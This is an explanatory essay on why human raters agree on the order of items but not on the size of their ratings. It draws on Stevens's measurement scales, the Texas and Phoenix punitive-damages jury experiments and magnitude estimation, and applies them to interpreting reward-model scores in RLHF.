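# Why human ratings can agree on order but disagree on size, and what this means for reward models

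## Reward models, rating scales and what their numbers can mean

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train reward models on human judgments. They then use the numbers to train the chatbot further or to choose among its answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

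People who judge the same things often rank them in much the same order but give them very different numbers. In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade asked 899 Texans eligible for jury service about lawsuits against companies. The participants agreed more on how the cases ranked than on the numbers each case deserved. This makes the size of a reward model's scores hard to interpret. If it scores one response 4 and another 1, the scores alone don't show whether the gap is large or whether the better response is four times as good. That depends on what the annotators (the people who supply the judgments) had to do, and on what sort of scale their numbers form.

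### From judgments to scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments of its responses and use those judgments to train a reward model. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, as *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains. The training data are mostly triples of a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred and a response that the annotator rejected. Training adjusts the model until the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points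 out that this method needs no labels for what score a response ought to have, so the scores are whatever numbers reproduce the annotators' choices.

Once trained, the reward model can score millions of responses in place of the annotators. One use is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes several responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest such algorithm, the reward multiplies each adjustment to the language model, so doubling a response's score doubles the adjustment. The size of the scores therefore affects training even if the annotators' judgments contained no information about size.

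### Four ways to ask for a judgment

Suppose a user asks "Why is the sky blue?" and a language model writes three responses:

- **A:** "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue light reaches you from every part of the sky."
- **B:** "Because sunlight scatters in the air."
- **C:** "Because the sky reflects the sea."

A is correct and explains the colour, B is correct but thin, and C is wrong.

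In a *pointwise rating* the annotator sees one response at a time and scores it. Lambert's typical five-point scale runs from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful response to 5 for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. A might get 5, B 3 and C 1. In a *ranking* the annotator sees all three and puts them in order. In a *pairwise comparison* the annotator sees two and picks one. In a *graded comparison* the annotator also marks how much better the chosen response is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". The answer is a single integer, like a pointwise rating, but it describes the pair rather than either response alone.

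Rankings and plain pairwise comparisons are ordinal feedback: they give the order and nothing else. Ratings and graded comparisons can serve as cardinal feedback, meaning that someone intends the differences or ratios between the numbers to carry information. (Intending it does not make it so.)

Ratings can be converted into rankings and pairwise comparisons, but the ratings can't be recovered from either. Ratings of 5, 3 and 1 for responses A, B and C imply the ranking A, B, C, which contains the pairwise comparisons A over B, A over C and B over C. Developers often split rankings into pairs this way. But nobody can tell from "A over B" whether B would have earned a 4 or a 1, or whether either response is any good. Even C would have won a comparison with something worse. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this asymmetry to argue for collecting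 pointwise labels, since pairwise labels can be derived from them.

The argument is sound, but the extra information is useful only if annotators mean roughly the same thing by a 4. Chaudhari and colleagues report that annotators often agree poorly on ratings and struggle to separate responses of similar quality when they see them one at a time. Comparisons do not obviously improve agreement, though, since the same survey cites a study in which annotators agreed no more on pairwise choices than on ratings.

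### What a change of numbers leaves standing

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members debated for seven years without agreeing, mostly because they could not settle what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed resolving the dispute by distinguishing several kinds of measurement according to how far one can change all the numbers without losing the information they represent.

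The reasoning is easiest to see with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) notes in setting out Stevens's principle, so a conclusion that holds in inches and fails in centimetres cannot be a conclusion about length. It is an accident of the numbering. Stevens applied this to scales that allow more drastic renumbering than a change of unit:

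- An **ordinal scale** allows any change that keeps the order. The hardness scale for minerals is the standard example.
- An **interval scale** allows only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Celsius becomes Fahrenheit this way: the size of the degree changes, and so does the location of zero.
- A **ratio scale** allows only x′ = ax, again with a positive. Inches become feet this way, and zero stays where it was.

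(Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, on which numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts.)

If responses A, B and C score 8, 4 and 2, three statements are true of these numbers: A beats B, A beats B by twice as much as B beats C, and A is twice as good as B. The table shows how one change of each kind affects each statement.

| Change made to every score | Scale types that allow it | A, B, C | Does A beat B? | A's lead over B, divided by B's lead over C | A divided by B |
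|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 8, 4, 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Multiply by 3 | Ratio, interval, ordinal | 24, 12, 6 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Double, then add 10 | Interval, ordinal | 26, 18, 14 | Yes | 2 | 1.44 |
| Square | Ordinal only | 64, 16, 4 | Yes | 4 | 4 |

"A beats B" is meaningful on an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. Comparing the sizes of leads, as in "A beats B by twice as much as C beats D", requires at least an interval scale. "A is twice as good as B" requires a ratio scale.

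Stevens offered a practical test that works well on feedback data. If the numbers would serve their purpose just as well after someone squared or cubed them, they do not form even an interval scale. A developer who only wants the top-rated response can square every rating and pick the same winner, but squaring can change the winner when the developer averages ratings. Suppose two annotators give one response a 5 and a 1, and another response a 4 and a 3. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the second response wins. If the developer squares the ratings first, the averages become 13 and 12.5, so the first response wins. Averaging five-point ratings therefore assumes that the steps between the points are equal. Stevens knew that psychologists made this assumption all the time and did not want to forbid it, since it often led to useful results, but he warned that such averages go wrong to the extent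 that the steps are unequal.

Training a standard reward model on pairwise comparisons depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the fit. The zero is therefore arbitrary, which rules out a ratio scale. The training data cannot support the claim that a response with a score of 4 is "twice as good" as one with a score of 2.

### Bounded scales and open-ended ones

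Stevens's types concern which conclusions the numbers can support. The form of scale given to the annotator is a separate matter. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, borrow two terms from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. A *category scale* has fixed, labelled ends, such as "not loud at all" and "very very loud". A *magnitude scale* has a meaningful zero and no upper limit, and the person's numbers should reflect ratios, so a tone that sounds twice as loud gets twice the number. In the laboratory, experimenters often fix the number for one reference tone, the modulus, to give everyone the same reference point.

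The five-point rating of response B is a category judgment, while a dollar value for B would be a magnitude judgment. The jury study used both kinds. Some participants rated cases on scales from 0 to 6, and others set punitive damages in dollars.

Magnitude scales do not necessarily yield ratio-scale measurements of quality, so they are not always stronger than category scales. Dollars are a ratio scale for money, since $200 is twice $100. But if an annotator would pay $200 for one response and $100 for another, it takes a further assumption to conclude that the first is twice as good, and another to compare those amounts with someone else's. On a category scale, the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 1 to 2, but the described endpoints give every annotator two reference points.

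Reward model scores fit neither description well. They have no upper limit, like a magnitude scale, but they lack the meaningful zero.

### Same order, different sizes

Researchers use several statistics to say how well raters agree, and these can give very different impressions of the same data.

*Rank correlation* compares only the order in which two raters put the items. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. *Ordinary correlation* uses the ratings themselves. It is 1 if multiplying one rater's numbers by a positive constant and then adding a constant gives exactly the other's numbers, and it falls as the fit gets worse. Differences in unit and starting point therefore don't affect it, but differences in spacing do.

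The *item share of variance* is a stricter measure. It is the proportion of the variation in all raters' pooled ratings that comes from some items being better than others. The rest comes from some raters giving high numbers to everything, individual reactions to particular items, and noise. If the share were 100 percent, anyone who knew which item was being rated could predict the rating exactly without knowing who the rater was.

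Take two imaginary raters, Ana and Ben, who both think that A is better than B and B better than C.

| Scale | Ana's scores for A, B, C | Ben's scores for A, B, C | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation | Item share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 8, 4, 2 | 80, 40, 20 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0 to 10 | 10, 1, 0 | 10, 9, 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 76% |

On the open-ended scale, Ben's numbers are ten times as large as Ana's. Both correlations are perfect, but the item share is only 25 percent because most of the variation comes from who is rating. On the bounded scale, the two use the same range but space their ratings differently. Perhaps Ana cares about explanation and finds the thin answer B barely better than the false answer C, while Ben cares about truth and finds B nearly as good as A. A's lead over B is nine times B's lead over C in Ana's ratings, but only one ninth of it in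 Ben's.

Ben's scores could be any increasing function of Ana's, however much it stretches or shrinks the gaps between them, and the two would still agree perfectly on order. A rank correlation of 1 therefore gives no information about whether two people see the same differences in quality.

The same split appears in real data. In a study reported by Kahneman and colleagues, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged 37 environmental and other public issues in one of four ways. Some rated importance from 0 to 6, and others stated how much they would pay towards a solution. The items accounted for 16 percent of the variance in the importance ratings and 4 percent in the dollar amounts. When the researchers replaced each person's answers with ranks, the shares rose to 28 and 23 percent. So the dollar answers held nearly as much information about order as the ratings did, even though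 people varied greatly in how they used dollars.

The averages looked far more consistent than individual people's answers. The rank correlation between the issues' average importance and average payment was 0.76. Each average covered 50 to 115 people, so individual quirks largely cancelled out. Kahneman and colleagues caution that correlations between group averages need not hold within any one person's answers. This matters for AI feedback because a single annotator often supplies the only judgment of a response.

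### What developers collect in 2025 and 2026

Lambert's textbook (latest edition November 2026) describes training reward models on rankings as common practice, with ratings often kept as supplementary data. Developers most often collect human preferences through graded comparisons, in which raters say which response is better and by how much, but much of the grading never reaches the reward model. Early work at Anthropic recorded preferences on an eight-point scale but trained only on which response won, and other developers have done the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) finds that the datasets open to outside analysis typically record only which response an annotator preferred.

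Some projects do keep the grades. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to respect privacy norms, scores a clear preference as 2 points, a slight one as 1 and a tie as 0, with a plus or minus sign to show which option the annotator preferred. It averages the annotators' votes and trains a model to predict the average. By Stevens's test, averaging treats the votes as an interval scale, so the step from a tie to a slight preference must equal the step from slight to clear.

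A growing share of the feedback comes from other AI models. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgment costs under a cent. Some teams collect no new labels. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its rewards from a publicly available reward model. AI judges work in the same formats as people. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) includes one judge prompt for scoring a single answer from 1 to 10 and another for ranking several answers.

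Developers also use AI judges to apply rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often written for a single prompt. The judge decides how far a response meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. In the simple version that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes, each criterion's score is multiplied by its weight, and the reward is the sum of the results. For the question about the sky, a rubric might contain two criteria, "attributes the colour to scattering" and "explains why blue and not red". A meets both, B only the first and C neither. With weights of 1 and 9, the rewards for A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, which are Ana's scores. With weights of 9 and 1, they are 10, 9 and 0, which are Ben's. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the gaps differ only because of the weights, which are often chosen by another language model.

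## The punitive-damages experiments: shared rankings, scattered awards

When an American jury finds a company liable for an injury, it awards compensatory damages to cover the victim's loss. It may add punitive damages to punish the company and deter others. Jurors set punitive damages in dollars, usually without a reference case to start from, and by the 1990s critics were calling the results a lottery.

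Sunstein and colleagues suspected that much of the trouble came from asking jurors for dollar amounts. Jurors might agree about how badly a company had behaved and still name very different sums, because they have no standard for converting anger into dollars. To test this, the researchers gave the same cases to different people and asked for answers in different units. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, the technical account of the experiment, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) reported substantial consensus about outrage and punishment but much more erratic dollar awards.

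### Ten cases and three questions

The researchers recruited 899 participants from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. They wrote ten short cases in which an injured customer sued the firm responsible. In one, a child was seriously harmed because of a faulty child-safety cap. Each case had versions with a medium-sized firm and a large one. Four of the cases also varied the injury between milder and more severe, which made 28 versions in total.

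Each participant judged one version of every case, assuming that the jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, and another rated how much the firm deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars. About 107 people answered each question for each version of a case.

Sunstein and colleagues explained how the three answers relate with what they called the outrage model. A firm's conduct provokes outrage, and how much it provokes depends largely on shared social norms. Outrage combines with the harm done to produce an intention to punish. To express that intention in dollars, a person must also consider what it would take to hurt this particular defendant, so the size of the firm matters only at this last step. The model predicts which answers each change to a case should affect, and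 the results matched its predictions.

| Change to the case | Outrage rating | Punishment rating | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder to more severe injury | No effect | Slightly higher | $727,599 to $1,171,251 |
| Medium to large firm | No effect | No effect | $526,398 to $1,009,994 |

A dollar award therefore carries some information that a punishment rating lacks, and part of the variation in awards is sensible. But that part cannot explain why people who read the same version, with the same firm and injury, named such different amounts.

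### Averages agree better than people do

Sunstein and colleagues split the participants by sex, ethnicity, income and age and compared the groups' average punishment ratings across the 28 versions. The correlation was 0.97 between men and women. The lowest correlation, between Black and Hispanic participants, was 0.96, and the median was 0.99.

Women's ratings were somewhat harsher than men's, by 0.37 points on the punishment scale and 0.52 on the outrage scale. The correlation does not reflect this difference in level, because men and women agreed on the order of the cases and roughly on their spacing.

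The researchers took the high correlations as evidence of a "bedrock" of shared moral intuitions, but noted that people within each group still varied considerably. Kahneman and colleagues report the shares of variance explained by the items, which show how much people varied.

| Question | Item share, raw answers | Item share, answers turned into ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (0 to 6) | 29% | 42% |
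| Punishment (0 to 6) | 49% | 58% |
| Punitive damages (dollars) | 6% | 51% |

Differences between the cases accounted for only about half of the variation in punishment ratings, and that was the highest share of the three measures. For dollar awards the share was 6 percent, so knowing which case someone was judging tells you almost nothing about the amount. When the researchers replaced each person's awards with ranks, the share rose to 51 percent. People who set dollar awards ordered the cases more consistently than people who rated outrage, and nearly as consistently as people who rated punishment.

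The share on ranks is also roughly the rank correlation to expect between two participants picked at random. That makes it about 0.5 for dollars and 0.6 for punishment, which is moderate agreement and a long way from 0.99. The two findings are compatible because individual quirks cancel out in averages, and the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool for studying the reliability of tests, shows how quickly. If the item share is *p*, the averages of two separate groups of *n* people should correlate at about

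*np* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*p*).

With *p* at 0.49, as for the raw punishment ratings, this gives 0.49 for two single raters, 0.92 for two groups of 12 and 0.98 for two groups of 50. So if men and women don't systematically disagree about which cases are worse, their near-perfect agreement as groups is expected even though individuals agree only moderately. That agreement is therefore no reason to trust one person's rating of one case.

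The item shares also depend on the choice of cases. Typical punishment ratings ran from about 0.5 for the mildest version to 5.1 for the worst, which is most of the scale. Half of the versions scored above 4. If the experiment had used only those, the cases would have differed much less, while the raters' quirks would probably have been about as large, so the item share would have fallen. An annotator choosing between two competent answers from the same chatbot is closer to rating only those versions than to rating the full set.

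### Simulating juries of twelve

A verdict comes from a jury, so the researchers wanted to know how much agreement to expect between groups of 12. Their participants had never met, so they simulated the juries in four steps:

1. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 answers at random from the people who had judged that version on the same question. They took the median answer as the jury's verdict.
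2. They drew a new jury for each version and took the medians again, as though every case had gone to trial a second time. The correlation between the two sets of 28 verdicts shows how far the outcome depends on the case and how far on who happened to serve.
3. They repeated the draw until they had 60 sets of verdicts for each of the three questions.
4. They correlated every set with every other set and took the median of the correlations.

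They also checked how well each kind of jury predicted the "community's award", the median of all dollar answers to a given version.

| | Outrage juries | Punishment juries | Dollar juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between sets of juries, 12 members | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between sets of juries, 30 members | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with the community's award, 12 members | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

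The next table shows what a correlation of 0.42 meant for a defendant's award. It lists five of the cases, all against a large firm, with the range that contained 95 percent of the simulated verdicts.

| Case | Average punishment verdict | Low end of awards | Median award | High end of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan (more severe injury) | 5.14 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $15,000,000 |
| Frank | 4.82 | $225,000 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
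| Susan | 3.27 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Carl | 2.64 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $750,000 |
| Sarah | 0.51 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

The firm that injured Joan could pay half a million dollars or fifteen million, depending on which jury hears the case. But almost any jury would make it pay more than the firm in Sarah's case, because the two cases are far apart in the ranking. Juries may order cases differently when they are close together, as Joan's and Frank's are.

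Kahneman and colleagues describe the 0.42 as a rank correlation, which would mean that dollar juries disagreed badly about order. This is probably a mistake, because the same team used the ordinary correlation when they repeated the analysis on later data. A few enormous awards can largely determine the ordinary correlation.

Their own figures point the same way. Kahneman and colleagues also analysed the logarithms of the awards. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal steps, so that $10,000, $100,000 and $1,000,000 become 4, 5 and 6. This raised the item share for dollars from 6 to 42 percent. For groups of 12, the Spearman-Brown formula turns a share of 6 percent into a correlation of 0.43, almost exactly what the simulation produced, and a share of 42 percent into 0.90. Logarithms leave the order of the verdicts alone, so a rank correlation would be the same before and after. Juries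 whose logged awards correlated at 0.90 could hardly have had a rank correlation of 0.42. (The formula is for averages and the simulated verdicts were medians, so the match is only rough.)

On this reading, dollar juries agreed about as well as punishment juries did on how to rank the cases and on the rough order of magnitude of each award. They disagreed about the amounts, probably because each person picks a private reference amount and scales the other awards from it, as the next section explains.

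### From punishment ratings to dollars

Surprisingly, the last row of the jury correlations shows that the verdicts of punishment juries, whose members never mentioned money, correlated more strongly with the community's award than those of dollar juries did.

The 28 versions ranked in much the same order by average punishment rating as by median award, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so a single curve can translate one into the other fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues fitted one curve for medium-sized firms and another for large ones. They used a power function, in which the award equals a constant times the rating raised to some power, and called the result a conversion function.

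To test it, they drew 100 dollar juries and 100 punishment juries for each version. They converted the punishment verdicts into dollars and measured how far every verdict fell from the community's award. The punishment juries came closer in 25 of the 28 versions. In the median version, the dollar juries' typical error was 2.18 times that of the punishment juries. In the version with Joan's more severe injury and a medium-sized firm, the community's award was $1,000,000. Dollar juries missed it by $913,481 on average, and punishment juries by $402,414.

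The method works because it removes the noise that arises when each of twelve people decides separately how to translate wrongdoing into dollars. They answer on a scale from 0 to 6 instead, and a single conversion function, estimated using data from everyone, turns their ratings into dollar amounts.

The error ratio may overstate how well the method would do on new cases, because the researchers fitted the function to the same community awards they later used as the target. The target also came from people who used dollars erratically. A median of about 107 answers is far steadier than a median of 12, but it isn't necessarily the right punishment.

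Sunstein and colleagues proposed a different reform for each of these problems. If the only problem is unpredictability, a function based on the public's own awards is enough to convert severity ratings into dollars. If ordinary people don't know what a given sum does to a company, experts who do know could write the function. In both designs, the jury judges severity and someone else decides how many dollars a given severity is worth. Developers divide the work in the same way when they have annotators label preferences "clear" or "slight" and then decide how many points each label is worth.

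### What deliberation did

Real jurors talk to each other, and discussion might pull extreme figures towards the middle. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, tested this with 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 mock juries of six (a few had five). Each jury considered one of 15 personal-injury cases. As before, compensation was always $200,000, and this time the firm's size was constant too.

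Each participant watched a video of an actor reading the case, read the text and wrote down a personal judgment. The jury then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. The members then repeated the whole exercise in the other unit, so each jury was asked for both a dollar award and a punishment rating, which in this experiment ran from 0 to 8. About 91 percent of juries agreed on a rating within the time limit, and 82 percent agreed on an award. The analysis covers the 401 juries that agreed on both.

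The researchers compared the verdicts with what individuals had written down before the discussion. The table sorts the cases by award size into groups of five and averages the figures within each group.

| Cases | Rating, individuals | Rating, juries | Median award, individuals | Median award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest awards | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
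| Five with the lowest awards | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

Discussion made people harsher about serious cases and more lenient about trivial ones. Psychologists call this group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. The shifts on the punishment scale were a few tenths of a point, but dollar awards in the worst cases grew fivefold. The median award to a seaman injured by molten sulphur rose from $1.5 million among individuals to $10 million among juries. In 21 percent of cases, the jury's verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand.

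The juries' awards also varied more, with a standard deviation of about $14.1 million, against $2.7 million for the medians of the jurors' own figures. Either discussion had added randomness, or it had only raised awards in an orderly way on a dollar scale, where larger amounts always vary more. To separate these explanations, Schkade and colleagues looked at how the spread of awards grew with their average from case to case. The relationship was essentially the same for individuals and juries, which favours the second explanation.

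When the researchers compared independent sets of mock juries, the correlation was 0.69 for punishment ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. The paper squares the second figure and concludes that only 6 percent of the variance in awards came from differences between cases. That estimate is too low, because the squared correlation measures how much of the variance in one set of awards the other set predicts. The item share, meaning the share of variance that comes from the cases themselves, is the correlation before squaring, or about 24 percent.

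The drop in agreement on dollar awards, from 0.42 in the first study to 0.24, may reflect jury size rather than deliberation, since these juries had six members instead of twelve. Applied to the Texan data, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts about 0.28 for groups of six, close to the mock juries' 0.24. The punishment ratings are more surprising, because the formula predicts 0.85 and the deliberating juries reached only 0.69. The comparison is loose, because the cases and the scale had changed, but it offers no sign that discussion improves on combining six separate opinions.

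Schkade and colleagues also looked at juries that had chosen exactly the same punishment rating. Among the 90 juries that settled on 4, labelled "substantial" punishment, the middle 80 percent of awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million. Among the 74 that chose 6, they ran from $500,000 to $25 million. (These juries had judged different cases, so agreement on the number need not mean agreement on everything else.)

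### How far the results carry over to real trials

The Texans read short written stories. They heard no lawyers or witnesses and did not know how much money the plaintiff wanted, a figure that pulls real awards towards it. All the cases involved injured customers, and Sunstein and colleagues warned that groups which agreed about these might disagree about other kinds of cases, such as civil rights violations. The Phoenix study added video, closing arguments and half an hour of discussion in a mock jury room, but this was still much less than a trial.

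The participants also judged ten cases in a row, while a juror judges one. To see whether this mattered, the researchers had everyone judge the first case alone, from a separate envelope, before seeing the other nine. People who judged a case alone tended to place it nearer the middle of the scale. With other cases for comparison, serious cases looked more serious and mild ones milder. The team considered this a much smaller source of arbitrary awards than the dollar scale. (In later work they found that comparison can even reverse the order of a financial case and a personal-injury case, which a later section takes up.)

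These weaknesses matter more for modeling a jury than for AI feedback, since annotators also tend to read short texts one after another and answer alone.

The sharpest dispute was over whether the experiments reflect real awards. In the commentary *Reconciling Experimental Incoherence with Real-World Coherence in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells argued that courts' awards are considerably more coherent than the experiments suggest. If awards were truly incoherent, they reasoned, the legal system should be close to collapse, and it plainly isn't. Their main evidence was earlier work on actual verdicts, in which the compensatory award explained 46 to 47 percent of the variation in punitive awards.

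Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002), in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, replied that this still leaves most of the variation unexplained. They also objected that the figure describes the logarithms of the awards, while defendants pay in dollars. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, $10,000 and $1,000,000 are only two steps apart. They cited a larger study in which Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott could explain up to half of the variation in punitive awards when they knew that a jury would make one, but only 1 or 2 percent when they did not.

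The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether to measure awards in dollars or in logarithms. The Texan awards also looked erratic in dollars and fairly orderly in logarithms. The logarithmic pattern is reassuring to someone who wants to know whether juries punish worse conduct more severely, but not to a company deciding how much money to set aside.

The experiments also differed from real trials because they fixed compensation, the best predictor of real punitive awards, at $200,000. Real juries may be more predictable because the compensatory award gives them a number to start from. Sunstein and colleagues accept this, but point out that a predictable award need not be a sensible one. Commercial fraud usually leads to larger compensation than personal injury does, so it will lead to larger punitive awards too, whether or not anyone thinks fraud is worse.

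The argument continued after the Supreme Court cut the punitive award against Exxon for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill from $2.5 billion to $500 million, partly because it was concerned that juries were unpredictable. *Variability in Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Heise and Wells, 2010) argued that data on real awards did not support that concern.

Exxon had also funded both the Texan and the Phoenix experiments. Both papers disclose this and state that the company is not responsible for the analysis or conclusions. Exxon's interest is a good reason to be careful with the proposals to take dollar decisions away from juries. It casts less doubt on the contrast between dollars and order, because Eisenberg's data on real verdicts, which Exxon's critics could also cite, show the same improvement when dollar amounts are converted to logarithms.

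## Magnitude judgments without a common reference point

Psychophysicists encountered the jurors' problem long before researchers asked Texans about punitive damages. A listener who must rate the loudness of a tone, using any number, is in much the same position as a juror who must name a sum. The listener's answer depends partly on the tone and partly on a unit the listener must invent.

### Magnitude estimation and the power law

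*Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes two versions of magnitude estimation. In one, the experimenter sets the reference number, or modulus, by telling the listener that the first tone has a loudness of 10, and the listener rates other tones in proportion to it. In the other, listeners choose their own modulus.

Results from this method led Stevens to the *power law*:

sensation = *k* × (stimulus)ⁿ

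Here *k* depends only on the unit, while the exponent *n* depends on the sense. Equal ratios between stimuli then produce equal ratios between sensations. Stevens put the exponent for loudness at about 0.3, so a sound needs roughly ten times the energy to seem twice as loud. A list from Appalachian State University gives larger exponents of 1.0 for the length of a line and 1.7 for the force of a squeeze. Doubling a line's length makes it look twice as long, but doubling the force of a squeeze makes it feel more than three times as strong.

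Stevens preferred magnitude estimates to category ratings. When he plotted category ratings against magnitude estimates for nine kinds of sensation, he got a curve in which a step near the top of the category scale covered a wider range of magnitude estimates than a step near the bottom. He concluded that the categories were unequal, but this follows only if the magnitude estimates are right, which later researchers doubted.

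Judgments of outrage or of the quality of a chatbot's answer can't be compared with a physical quantity, the way judgments of loudness can be compared with sound level in decibels. Researchers can still check whether two kinds of judgment are systematically related, and magnitude estimates are usually a power function of category ratings of the same items. The function that converted punishment ratings into dollars had this form.

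### What free numbers have in common

Kahneman and colleagues point out that a dollar award is a magnitude judgment made without a modulus, or common reference point. They found that dollar awards behave much like numerical estimates of loudness.

People agree fairly well on ratios. If one listener calls two tones 4 and 6, and another calls the first tone 40, that listener will probably call the second something near 60. People agree much less on levels, because some give high numbers to everything and others give low ones. The answers to any single item are skewed, with most bunched towards the low end and a few very large. The spread of the answers grows roughly in proportion to their average, which does not happen with category ratings. In the museum study of public issues, the correlation between a person's average payment and the standard deviation of those payments was 0.93. Among the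 Texans who set damages, it was 0.90.

These patterns make sense if people's quirks multiply their answers instead of adding a fixed amount to them. A juror who thinks in units twice as large as everyone else's would turn a $10,000 award into $20,000 and a $1 million award into $2 million. Because a few people can be off by a factor of a hundred, Stevens advised experimenters to use medians. He also noted that the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging logarithms, is often close to the median.

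### A model of the rater

The regularities fit into one equation for the number *x* that rater *i* gives to item *j*:

log *x*(*i*, *j*) = log *m*(*i*) + *b*(*i*) log *s*(*j*) + error(*i*, *j*)

- *s*(*j*) is the strength of the item, the part of the judgment that all the raters share.
- *m*(*i*) is the rater's private modulus. Doubling it doubles every number the rater gives.
- *b*(*i*) is how far the rater stretches or squeezes ratios. When the strength doubles, a rater with *b* = 1 doubles the number and a rater with *b* = 2 quadruples it.
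- The error term covers everything else, including slips and any personal reaction to that particular item.

Raters can differ in *m* and *b* and still rank the items identically, provided *b* is positive. Only the error term can make them disagree about order, most easily when two items have nearly the same strength, because a small error can then swap them.

Even a perfect fit would not determine the size of the ratios. Squaring every *s* and halving every *b* leaves the predicted ratings exactly the same, so data of this kind cannot show whether one item is twice as strong as another or four times. Stevens described a scale with this property, the *logarithmic interval scale*, which allows any change of the form x′ = axᵇ with *a* and *b* positive. It can support the claim that A exceeds B by a larger ratio than B exceeds C, but not the claim that A is twice as good as B. The second claim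 requires the assumption that people who write a number twice as large mean "twice".

### Three raters who disagree about nothing

Suppose three raters with moduli of 1, 10 and 1000 judge four items whose strengths are in the ratio 1:2:4:8. All three raters have *b* = 1 and make no errors.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Modulus 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
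| Modulus 1000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Differences between items account for about 15 percent of the variance. Another 56 percent comes from the raters' different overall levels, and the remaining 29 percent arises because the third rater's gaps between items are a thousand times as wide as the first's.

Because the raters' scales differ by a multiplying factor, taking logarithms makes the gaps between items the same for every rater, but it also lowers the item share to 7 percent. Each doubling becomes a step of 0.3, so the 29 percent that came from unequal gaps disappears. However, the three moduli become 0, 1 and 3, and the differences between them are large compared with the 0.9 that separates the weakest item from the strongest.

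Subtracting each rater's average logarithm from that rater's logarithms gives all three raters the same values, −0.45, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.45, so the item share is 100 percent. Dividing each rater's numbers by their geometric mean does the same thing without logarithms. Using ranks also gives 100 percent, because all three raters rank the items in the same order.

The raw averages for the four items are 337, 674, 1348 and 2696, which have the right ratios even though nearly all of each average comes from the third rater. The ratios are right only because every rater judged every item. If the first rater alone had judged item 4 and the third rater alone had judged item 1, the strongest item would have scored 8 and the weakest 1,000. Real juries are in this position because each sees a single case, and so are annotators who choose their own numbers for a few responses each. Agreement on order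 can't help unless the same person judges several items.

*Noisy Law* (Sunstein, 2025) extends the point from punitive damages to awards for libel and for pain and suffering, and to fines for environmental harm. Judgments on such scales vary widely even where there is no reason to think that people disagree about anything meaningful, as with the three raters.

Real data also contain other kinds of disagreement, and the mix differs between the two dollar studies. Taking logarithms brought the item share to 42 percent for the Texans' awards, close to the 51 percent for ranks, but only to 8 percent for the museum visitors' payments, against 23 percent for ranks. If ranking mainly removes differences in level, private moduli account for very roughly 18 percent of the variation in the logged awards and 65 percent in the logged payments. The museum study therefore resembles the example of the three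 raters. In the jury study, personal reactions to particular cases and random noise seem to have mattered more than private moduli. The dollar scale magnified both, because an error that multiplies a large award by five changes it by millions of dollars.

### What the remedies repair

The simplest remedy is to give all raters the same modulus, a fixed number for one item. If the experimenter says that item 1 is a 10, all three raters answer 10, 20, 40 and 80, and their ratings match without any arithmetic afterwards.

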